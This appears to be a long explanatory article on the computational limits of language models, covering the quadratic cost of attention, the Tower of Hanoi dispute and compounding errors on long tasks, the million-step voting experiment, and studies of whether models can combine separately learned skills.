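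The formula N²d gives only 887,808 operations for this prompt, and the total is about 123,000 times larger. The formula counts one layer and leaves out constant factors, but correcting for both still gives only about 100 million operations, or 0.1 percent of the total. Nearly all of the operations come from the term that the proof ignores. *LLM Inference Costs* gives a similar breakdown for LLaMA 7B, an older Meta model, in which comparisons between tokens make up about 5 percent of the operations until the text gets very long.

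In Llama-3.2-3B, the quadratic part of the computation equals the linear part at around 19,000 tokens, or at about twice that if the software skips the comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't use. Counting both parts, a task that takes n³ operations, where n is the prompt length, would exceed the work of a single pass only for prompts longer than about 200,000 tokens, which the model can't accept.

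### Checking another agent's work

The claim about verification assumes that checking an answer takes as long as finding it. As hwayne points out, a problem can take exponential time to solve but only polynomial time to check. Matrix multiplication, one of the paper's own examples, has a fast check that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. To test whether A × B = C, the check multiplies a random vector of 0s and 1s by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same vector. If C is wrong, at least half of the possible vectors reveal the error.

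For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, and one round of this check takes three million. After 20 rounds, the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million.

Sikka and Sikka use a harder example, the task of proving that a route through n cities is the shortest possible. The worst case for that task may well be as bad as they suggest, but their general claim doesn't follow from it. Partial checks can also be useful in practice. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, points out that an AI system that is right 90 percent of the time can be very valuable if its users can identify the other 10 percent. He gives the example of checking that the inputs to a transaction equal its outputs, which can prove that something is wrong with the transaction but not that the transaction is right.

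The checker doesn't have to be a language model, and an agent can also hand the original calculation to ordinary software. Financial Express replies in an opinion piece on the paper that the model still has to decide when to do so, and that a model unaware of its own ceiling "may not know when to reach for the calculator". This is a reasonable worry about reliability, but the hierarchy theorem doesn't support it. Recognizing that a prompt asks for a matrix product is much easier than computing the product, and developers can require agents to do all arithmetic in code. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents fail to recognize that they need a tool.

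### What can be proved

A finite token budget limits what a model can compute. If a transformer may write at most n tokens on an input of length n, a Turing machine can simulate it in about n² steps, by Merrill and Sabharwal's bound. It follows from the time-hierarchy theorem that the transformer cannot solve some problems that are solvable in n³ steps. Unlike the result about tracking shuffles, this one does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

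The cap is still a resource limit. With n² tokens, the bound rises to about n⁴ steps and no longer excludes that problem, although the theorem guarantees a harder one that it does exclude. The argument also doesn't establish how often the transformer fails, the same objection Suzuki and colleagues raised about uncomputable questions.

Exponentially long answers are a different case, because no computer or person could list the 2¹⁰⁰ strings in a reasonable time. This limit isn't specific to language models.

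### Why attention seems to need quadratic time

The N² in the paper's budget reflects real computation, even though it doesn't cap what agents can do. At a million tokens, an attention layer compares about 500 billion pairs. Feyza Duman Keles, Pruthuvi Mahesakya Wijewardena and Chinmay Hegde showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) that no method can compute attention in substantially less than quadratic time if the *strong exponential time hypothesis*, a well-known conjecture, is true. The conjecture holds that, in the worst case, no method of finding values for k yes-or-no variables that satisfy every clause of a logical formula is much faster than trying all 2ᵏ combinations.

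Formulas can be connected to attention by splitting the k variables into two halves, each with N = 2^(k/2) possible settings. Each setting gets a vector with one coordinate per clause, which is 0 if the setting satisfies that clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors have a dot product of zero. Comparing all pairs takes N² = 2ᵏ dot products. A method that found a pair with dot product zero in N^1.9 steps would solve the formula in about 2^(0.95k) steps, which the conjecture rules out.

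An attention layer can search for such a pair. The tokens for the first half attend to those for the second, with each score set to −2 ln N times the dot product. Attention takes the exponential of each score, which is 1 when the dot product is zero and at most 1/N² otherwise. The nonmatching tokens together contribute at most 1/N, so even a single match is easy to detect. A fast method for computing attention would therefore also give a fast method for the formulas.

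Keles and colleagues extend the result to approximate attention. They also give a linear-time approximation that replaces the exponential with a polynomial, but its running time grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree, so it is practical only when a rough approximation is enough.

In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024), Josh Alman and Hantao Yu studied what a model loses by running in less than quadratic time. They proved that a transformer can find the most similar pair in a collection of documents and that, under a closely related conjecture, no method can do this in substantially less than quadratic time. A model that replaces attention with something faster must therefore fail on some collections, unless it makes up the time by writing more tokens.

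### Cheaper designs

Both results concern the worst case for long inputs. Ordinary text may rarely require every comparison, and developers have tried several ways to avoid most of them.

| Design | Cost for N tokens | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Linear | Direct access to tokens outside the window |
| Fixed-size state | Linear | Exact recall of texts too long for the state |
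| Token selection | Quadratic for a cheap first search, linear for the rest | Any relevant token that the search misses |
| Hybrid | Quadratic in some layers, linear in others | Part of the saving |

With an attention window of 4,096 tokens, a layer makes about 120 times fewer comparisons in a million-token text than it would with full attention. Information from further back has to pass through several layers to reach the current token.

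Models with a fixed-size state, such as Mamba (2023), process text as recurrent networks do, without going back to earlier tokens. The counting argument for stored facts applies to this state too, so these models can't repeat every long text word for word. But they use considerably less memory on long texts than a transformer, which stores vectors for every earlier token. For Llama-3.2-3B, these vectors take up about 15 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, more than twice as much as the model's parameters.

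DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses token selection. A small component scores all earlier tokens, and the main attention step uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. The scoring is still quadratic but takes much less computation per pair.

By 2026, hybrids were an established choice for open models. Olmo Hybrid and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, both from that year, use full attention in about one layer out of four and recurrent layers in the rest. This removes roughly three-quarters of the quadratic computation, but the remainder still grows as N². The Chinese company MiniMax used a hybrid for its M1 model in 2025, then returned to full attention for M2 a few months later because its larger hybrids had done worse on multi-step reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their leading models, so it is unclear how common these methods are at the frontier.

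The recurrent layers perform fewer operations than attention on a long text, yet suitable ones can track a series of shuffles that a fixed-depth transformer cannot. They are therefore also a counterexample to the idea that a model's ability depends on how many operations it performs.

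## Tower of Hanoi and the collapse of accuracy on long tasks

A model can have enough computation for every step of a task and still fail because it has to get so many steps right. The best-known evidence comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025), in which a team at Apple gave language models four puzzles of adjustable size and found that accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. The team suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics replied that the models had understood the puzzles and that the experiment was flawed.

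### The four puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other color. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

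| Puzzle | Fewest moves for size n | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | Around n = 4 (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Roughly proportional to n | Around 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to n | By 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models that write a long chain of thought with similar models that don't. The pairs were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Any legal solution counted, even if it wasn't the shortest.

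On the smallest puzzles, the models without long chains of thought did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed on large ones. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more tokens, but they began to write fewer as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they usually had plenty of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this decline as a limit on how far reasoning can scale with problem difficulty.

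The researchers also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. This surprised the researchers because following a method should take less computation than finding one. However, the Checker Jumping result is weak evidence. The algorithm in that prompt is a backtracking search, which tries moves until some sequence works, so the model still had to search for the solution.

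### Long but not difficult

To move the largest of n disks, a player must first transfer the other n − 1 to the spare peg. The player must then move the largest disk and transfer the others on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, but choosing the next move remains easy. The player alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg around a fixed cycle and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The direction of the cycle depends on whether the number of disks is even or odd. Twenty disks have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, legal arrangements, but a player who follows this rule never has to search among them.

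Length is thus a poor measure of difficulty. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a critical comment on the Apple study, points out that finding the shortest solution in Blocks World is NP-hard, although those solutions are far shorter than the Tower of Hanoi's. According to *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), how well a model can learn a puzzle also depends on the number of available moves and how local their effects are.

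The Apple results also show that a puzzle with a longer solution is not always harder for a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing puzzles with several pairs are rare on the web and that the models therefore saw few of them in training.

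### The dispute over the experiment

Lawsen, who credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the answers were too long for the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows the 4,095 moves for 12 disks but not the 8,191 for 13. An earlier version of the comment put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that the models repeated the whole list of moves at every step. The revised comment corrects this and acknowledges that the models failed well before reaching the limit. It argues that they cut their answers short, and cites a replication in which a model stopped listing moves and wrote that the pattern continues.

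In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the tests with more than 12 disks and reported where the first wrong move occurred. With ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, it typically came within the first 100 or so. Abbreviating the answer wouldn't explain a wrong move that early. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found no truncated answers with a budget of 30,000 tokens, so the token limit wasn't the main cause of the failures in its tests either.

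Another way to test the objection is to ask for shorter answers. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and had trouble with as few as four disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. The copies kept writing many tokens on puzzles they couldn't solve, so the failures don't depend on a drop in reasoning tokens.

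Lawsen was right about River Crossing. The original experiment gave models a score of zero on puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues now report only the results for fewer than six pairs, but they reply that most of the models failed from three pairs onward.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle takes more moves but is easier, because one pair can stay with the boat and take the others across one pair at a time. This keeps every actor with their own agent and takes 197 crossings. Very few sequences of crossings solve the smaller puzzle.

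Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing the 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate their accuracy precisely. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to measure whether models can carry out the steps themselves.

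The program test shows that the models can state the method, but it doesn't measure how reliably they can follow it move by move. It still weakens the case for a general limit on AI systems, because a system that can run code doesn't need to write out the moves.

### Errors that compound

Compounding errors may explain much of the collapse. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, its probability of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used a similar argument in a 2023 talk to claim that models generating text one token at a time are "doomed".

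With 99 percent accuracy per step, the probability of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. For an even chance of getting them all right, the error rate e must satisfy (1 − e)^1,048,575 = 0.5. This gives e ≈ 0.693/1,048,575, or about 7 errors in 10 million moves.

By the same formula, a small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s as ln s/ln p, where p is its accuracy per step. For a 50 percent chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy, 693 at 99.9 percent and 6,931 at 99.99 percent. The last improvement would add less than one percentage point to the score on a test with short questions, but it makes the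 achievable task ten times as long. Task length can therefore keep growing steadily even as the gains in accuracy per step shrink.

Compounding also explains why the collapse looks abrupt. One more disk doubles the number of moves, so it squares the probability of success. A model that solves 90 percent of puzzles at one size solves 81 percent with one more disk, 43 percent with three more and 3 percent with five more, although its error rate per move hasn't changed.

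In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops in accuracy. They propose that accuracy should decline gradually if a model is genuinely reasoning, and that an abrupt collapse indicates pattern matching. But the compounding formula, which their paper also gives, predicts an abrupt collapse even for a system that applies the correct method and only rarely makes a mistake.

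*Lost in Context* (2026) reports accuracy by number of disks for five models, which allows a rough check of the formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate. The last column below gives the constant error rate that would produce each result if the model used the shortest solution.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy | Implied errors per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 96% | 0.6 |
| 7 | 127 | 82% | 1.6 |
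| 8 | 255 | 55% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 16% | 1.8 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 1.0 |

The implied rate varies by less than a factor of four while the number of moves rises by a factor of 65, so the formula fits approximately. The other four models scored between 22 and 41 percent at eight disks, and none succeeded at 12. The models in both 2026 studies date from 2025, so newer models may have different breaking points.

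*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests the explanation more directly. Models had to give the first few moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labeled in random order so that the models couldn't recite a memorized solution. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of requested moves rose, and the results fit a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate.

Shojaee and colleagues object that chance isn't the main cause. Language models normally choose each token at random according to the probabilities they calculate. When the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, it still failed at eight disks, where it had succeeded 18 percent of the time with random choices. But the most likely token can also be wrong, so errors can compound without randomness. The comparison is also rather coarse. Eight disks have only one starting position, so a model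 that makes no random choices should give the same answer each time and score either 0 or 100 percent.

### When the error rate changes

The formula assumes a constant error rate throughout the task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had all the information they needed, and all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But without a chain of thought, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

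Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the record, the more often the models made new ones. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way. Larger models coped better with long error-free records, but they remained sensitive to wrong answers. For models like these, pⁿ overestimates the chance of getting n steps right if p is the accuracy of the first step.

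This effect disappeared when Qwen3 models wrote a chain of thought on each turn. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong, possibly because the chains of thought didn't refer back to the earlier totals.

Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

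| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, couldn't complete more than six steps. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. That error rate is much lower than the rates for the Tower of Hanoi, but adding a two-digit number is a different kind of step. Sinha and colleagues also note that a model could in theory add the numbers in parallel, so the task may not measure how many consecutive steps a model can complete.

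### When errors can be corrected

LeCun's argument also assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but in the Tower of Hanoi it often can, because every legal move is reversible. A legal move in the wrong direction only makes the solution longer. An illegal move in the final answer counted as a failure in the Apple study, but a model can look for such moves in its chain of thought before it answers.

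Suppose a model makes an error in 1 percent of steps but corrects 99 percent of these errors. It then leaves an error uncorrected in 1 of every 10,000 steps, and the length of task it has an even chance of completing grows from 69 steps to about 6,900. If the share of errors it corrects stays the same, accuracy still declines exponentially with task length, but more slowly. To complete tasks of any length reliably, the model needs checks that become more reliable as the task grows.

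This also helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when asked for only a few moves at a time. Dividing the work into shorter answers doesn't reduce the number of moves that must be right, and nothing in that experiment corrected a wrong move before the next request.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks by dividing the task into steps and correcting errors. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the rule for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. Ordinary software passed this position to the next call.

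For every move, the system collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of any other. If each answer is correct with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on the order of 1 in 1,000 for answers of normal length. If the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and errors are independent, the formula gives these results for the whole puzzle.

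| Required lead, k | Expected number of wrong moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | About 1,050 | About 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | About 1 | 35% |
| 3 | About 0.001 | 99.9% |

With a lead of three, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. By the same formula, a model that got one move in ten wrong would need a lead of only eight for a 95 percent chance of success.

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the expected number of calls grows as s log s. The run made at least three calls per move, for a total of more than 3 million. Meyerson and colleagues found that small models had error rates comparable to those of reasoning models on single moves, so the run didn't need an expensive model. They estimate that using GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

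Voting on longer stretches would cost far more, because the system compares whole answers, and long answers with occasional errors rarely match. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, their formula implies that assigning 10,000 moves to each call would multiply the expected cost by more than 10,000. In the addition task, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on many-step answers hardly increased the number of steps a model could complete.

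Voting also works badly if a model tends to repeat the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that very long answers, and answers in the wrong format, often contained confused reasoning. The error rate rose to around 10 percent for answers of more than about 700 tokens. The system therefore discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. Some answers misread the order of the disks on one peg and proposed moving disk 13 onto disk 14, although disk 2 was on top.

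The run shows that a fixed error rate per step doesn't cap the length of task a system can complete if it can check each step. Longer tasks need more computation, so resources limit their length, but the extra computation for checking grows slowly. The run doesn't show that a single model could write out a million moves in one answer.

Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the rule and decided in advance what counted as a step. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, but say they wanted to study how reliably models execute a known plan. *LEAD* (2026) also gives models the strategy, for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. It distinguishes between choosing the wrong move and choosing the correct move but working out the resulting position incorrectly.

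In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also had the model divide up the problem. They used some calls to GPT-4.1 mini to propose ways to split a multiplication into smaller parts, and others to vote on the proposals and the partial results. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers. Each split was still fairly easy to find and check. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that no one can divide into such small steps, or that would take too much computation to divide.

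## Whether models can combine skills they were taught separately

A model may carry out each step of a problem reliably and still be unable to combine them. If it can use only the combinations of skills that appeared in its training, the number of combinations limits what it can learn. A thousand skills form 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples, 41 billion sets of four and 8 trillion sets of five.

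With 1,000 skills and 100 tokens per example, showing every combination of three once would take about 17 billion tokens, a small part of the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3. Showing every combination of five would take over 800 trillion. No training set can cover that many, and ordinary text probably repeats familiar combinations much more often than it produces new ones. A learner can handle combinations missing from its data if it has the individual skills and a way of combining them, but otherwise it is limited to the ones it has seen.

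### Multiplication and logic grids

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case that language models don't compose. Their tasks included multiplication and Einstein's puzzle, in which clues such as "The Englishman lives in the red house" determine the resident, color and other attributes of each house in a row.

In early 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time. For two four-digit numbers, its accuracy was 4 percent, according to Quanta Magazine. It always solved logic puzzles with two houses and two attributes per house, which have four possible arrangements. Its accuracy was 10 percent with four houses and four attributes, which have 331,776 arrangements, and zero with five of each, which have about 25 billion.

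To test whether lack of practice explained these scores, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication problems. The training data included three-digit by three-digit and four-digit by two-digit problems, but no four-digit by three-digit problems. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practiced, but got only 2 percent of four-digit by three-digit problems right. Training on worked solutions also did not carry over to larger problems. Continuing to train long after accuracy had leveled off did not help either, and cost $50,000 without worked solutions and $40,000 with them.

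To find out where the correct answers came from, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a *computation graph*, with a node for every intermediate value and arrows to the values computed from it. Parts of a test problem's graph had appeared in the training data much more often when GPT-3 answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. For one problem size that wasn't in its training data, 82.3 percent of GPT-3's correct answers followed at least one wrong step. The researchers conclude that the models match pieces of calculations from their training data. Their evidence is a correlation, since they couldn't inspect the models' internal activations.

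Dziri and colleagues also prove a version of the compounding formula from the Tower of Hanoi that allows for lucky recoveries. If a model makes an error with probability ε at each step, and recovers from one by luck with probability at most c, its chance of a correct result falls toward a level no higher than c/(c + ε) as the number of steps grows. With ε = 1 percent and c = 0.1 percent, that level is about 9 percent. The proof again assumes a fixed error rate. They also note that transformers can in principle solve all the tasks they tested.

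Multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one takes the same operations as multiplying two three-digit numbers, just more of them. The GPT-3 experiment therefore shows that the model couldn't extend a method to longer problems, which is not quite the same as being unable to combine separate skills.

The 2023 scores are also a poor guide to later systems. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) mentions that some recent commercial models multiply long numbers correctly, though perhaps with tools. With tools, a model can also pass the clues of a logic grid to a standard solver. Without tools, the voting system that Meyerson and colleagues built from GPT-4.1 mini could multiply five-digit numbers. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used further training to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on logic grids from 30 to 91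 percent. None of these results gives the unaided accuracy of a leading 2026 model on the original tests.

### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Bai and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. When trained only on questions and answers, a two-layer model got less than 1 percent right, and a 12-layer model did no better. The two-layer design reached 100 percent when the researchers started with examples that included the written steps and removed a few more steps each round until only the question and answer were left.

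The difficulty lies in the middle digits of the product. If we number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, the product's digit 3 depends on

a₀b₃ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₃b₀

plus a carry, which in turn depends on six other products of digits. The model with ordinary training soon learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and eventually digit 2, but never digits 3 to 6. In the successful model, the first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at earlier tokens, where the second layer could collect them. When Bai and colleagues gave the ordinary model the extra task of predicting the running sum at each digit, it learned to multiply too, without seeing any written steps.

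*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distance between the relevant digits results from how the model lays out the calculation and is not the real obstacle. In the method taught at school, each step involves only two digits and a carry. Neither explanation implies a hard limit, since two layers are enough to multiply four-digit numbers once training finds the right parameters.

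The way numbers are presented to a model affects how well it adds them. Tom Goldstein's team at the University of Maryland marked each digit with its position in the number and trained a model on numbers of up to 20 digits. According to Quanta Magazine, the model then added 100-digit numbers with 98 percent accuracy, compared with about 3 percent without the marking.

### Larger models and larger combinations

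Arora and Goyal (2023) argue in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that models learn to combine skills as a by-product of getting better at predicting text. They attribute a model's *excess loss*, the part of its prediction error that doesn't reflect real uncertainty about the next word, to misunderstandings. They assume that each piece of text requires k skills drawn at random from a long list, and that multiple-choice questions can detect whether a model understands the piece. They also assume that errors on these questions closely track the excess loss, which roughly halves when parameters and data both increase tenfold.

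Suppose a model misunderstands 10 percent of the pieces. Because each piece draws its skills at random, these failures can't be heavily concentrated on a large share of the skills, so the model must be fairly competent at most of them. Now take a larger model that misunderstands only 5 percent, and join the pieces two by two. The model fails on a joined piece if it fails on either half, which happens at most 10 percent of the time, and the 2k skills in a joined piece form k random pairs. So the smaller model's guarantee for single skills holds for pairs of skills in the larger one. Another tenfold increase extends it to sets of four, and the next to sets of eight.

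Arora and Goyal illustrate this with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at individual skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold increases, to 10 trillion tokens, a model should be good at most sets of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such sets. Even if every token completed a different set, the training data would contain fewer than one in 100 trillion of them.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that skills mix at random. If they do, nearly every new text contains an unfamiliar combination, so a model whose loss keeps falling on new text must be handling unfamiliar combinations. But the loss could fall without any such ability if writers mostly reuse a few common combinations. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the theory does not specify what the skills are or how they combine in practice. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that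 the guarantee covers only text like the training data, and that a model may never learn some skills or combinations.

If the theory is right, training resources limit how many skills a model can combine at once. Doubling that number takes about 100 times as much training computation, because computation grows with both parameters and data. Arora and Goyal present this as a minimum rate of improvement, so actual progress could be faster.

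### Successes that a model could not have copied

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether models can combine skills. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. They then picked k skills and a topic at random and asked a model to write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences, illustrating all the skills. GPT-4 graded the texts, and the researchers checked samples of the grades. Each model had three attempts at a combination, and the best one counted.

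| Full marks, by number of skills | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The stricter version left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text named. In the LLaMA-2 family, scores dropped off at two skills for the 7-billion-parameter model and at three for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. This is the direction Arora and Goyal predicted, but three models are too few to test the rate they predicted.

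Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of GPT-4's successes it could have copied. In RedPajama, a public collection of training text, they put the average frequency of a skill at no more than 0.0144 per sentence, that of a topic at no more than 0.0022, and the number of sentences at no more than 50 billion. If skills occur independently, the expected number of sentences with a given topic and five given skills is

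0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07.

At most about 7 percent of the combinations can therefore appear in the collection, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12 percent in the stricter version, so at least two-fifths of its successes must have been on combinations that weren't in the collection. For six skills, the expected number of sentences per combination is 0.001 and GPT-4 succeeded on 8 percent, so nearly all its successes were new. With four skills, the formula gives almost five sentences per combination, so the argument can't show that any of its successes were new.

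OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4's training data. If it contained twice as many sentences as RedPajama, the result for five skills would no longer hold, but the result for six would hold until the data were about 80 times as large. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, and each percentage comes from at most 100 combinations. The calculation still makes it hard to argue that GPT-4 could only repeat combinations it had seen, at least for skills like metaphor and red herring, which can appear side by side in a text. Multiplication is different because each step needs the exact result of an earlier one.

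### Harder problems, new combinations and new strategies

Sun and colleagues built OMEGA to test separately the abilities that *Faith and Fate* had tested together. Programs generate OMEGA's mathematics problems from 40 templates and compute the answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 problems for each kind of test. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the approaches that led to correct answers more likely.

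| What the test required | Practiced in training | Tested on | Gain on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harder problem of a known type | Counting rectangles in an octagon | Counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure | 53 points on logic grids, 8 in geometry |
| A new combination | Common factors of integers; roots of polynomials | Common factors of polynomials | Mostly small; none in this example |
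| A new strategy | Equations that yield to trying likely roots | Equations that need a substitution | Close to zero in most settings |

One problem that required a new strategy was x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. Trying likely roots doesn't solve it, but substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is quadratic in t⁵. Training sometimes made the model less flexible. The untrained model solved 70 percent of the matrix rank problems that called for an unfamiliar approach, and training lowered this by 30 percentage points.

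The results for new combinations are the most relevant to the supposed cap. Training raised the model's accuracy on one geometry skill from 13 percent to over 80, but its accuracy on problems that combined practiced skills rose by only a few points in most settings. The largest gain was 15 points, and it shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced either skill with a related one. Practicing skills separately wasn't enough for this model to learn to combine them well, but it had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1,000 problems, so the result doesn't show what larger models would learn.

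Sun and colleagues also tested leading models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and found that accuracy fell to near zero as the problems got harder. Compounding errors don't seem to explain all of the drop. In R1's wrong answers about matrix rank, calculation made up about 65 percent of the chain of thought on the easiest problems but less than 40 percent on the hardest. R1's calculations became more accurate as the problems got harder, but it guessed more often.

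### How many combinations training must include

Later experiments suggest that models need to practice some combinations, but not all. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small open models to update lists, search trees and similar data structures. Some models practiced single operations, such as inserting an item, and others practiced sequences of operations. Practice on single operations hardly improved performance on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Practice on sequences improved performance on both single operations and sequences, and some of the gain on problems of length 5–10 carried over to problems of length 30. Models that learned by imitating worked solutions did much worse on the longer problems than those trained by reinforcement learning. The training method that Dziri and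 colleagues used on GPT-3 may therefore have contributed to its failure.

One reason for the difference is that a model practicing single operations always starts from a correct list. In a sequence, it has to work from its own earlier results, so an early mistake makes the later results wrong. Sequences also produce intermediate states that may never appear in single-operation exercises.

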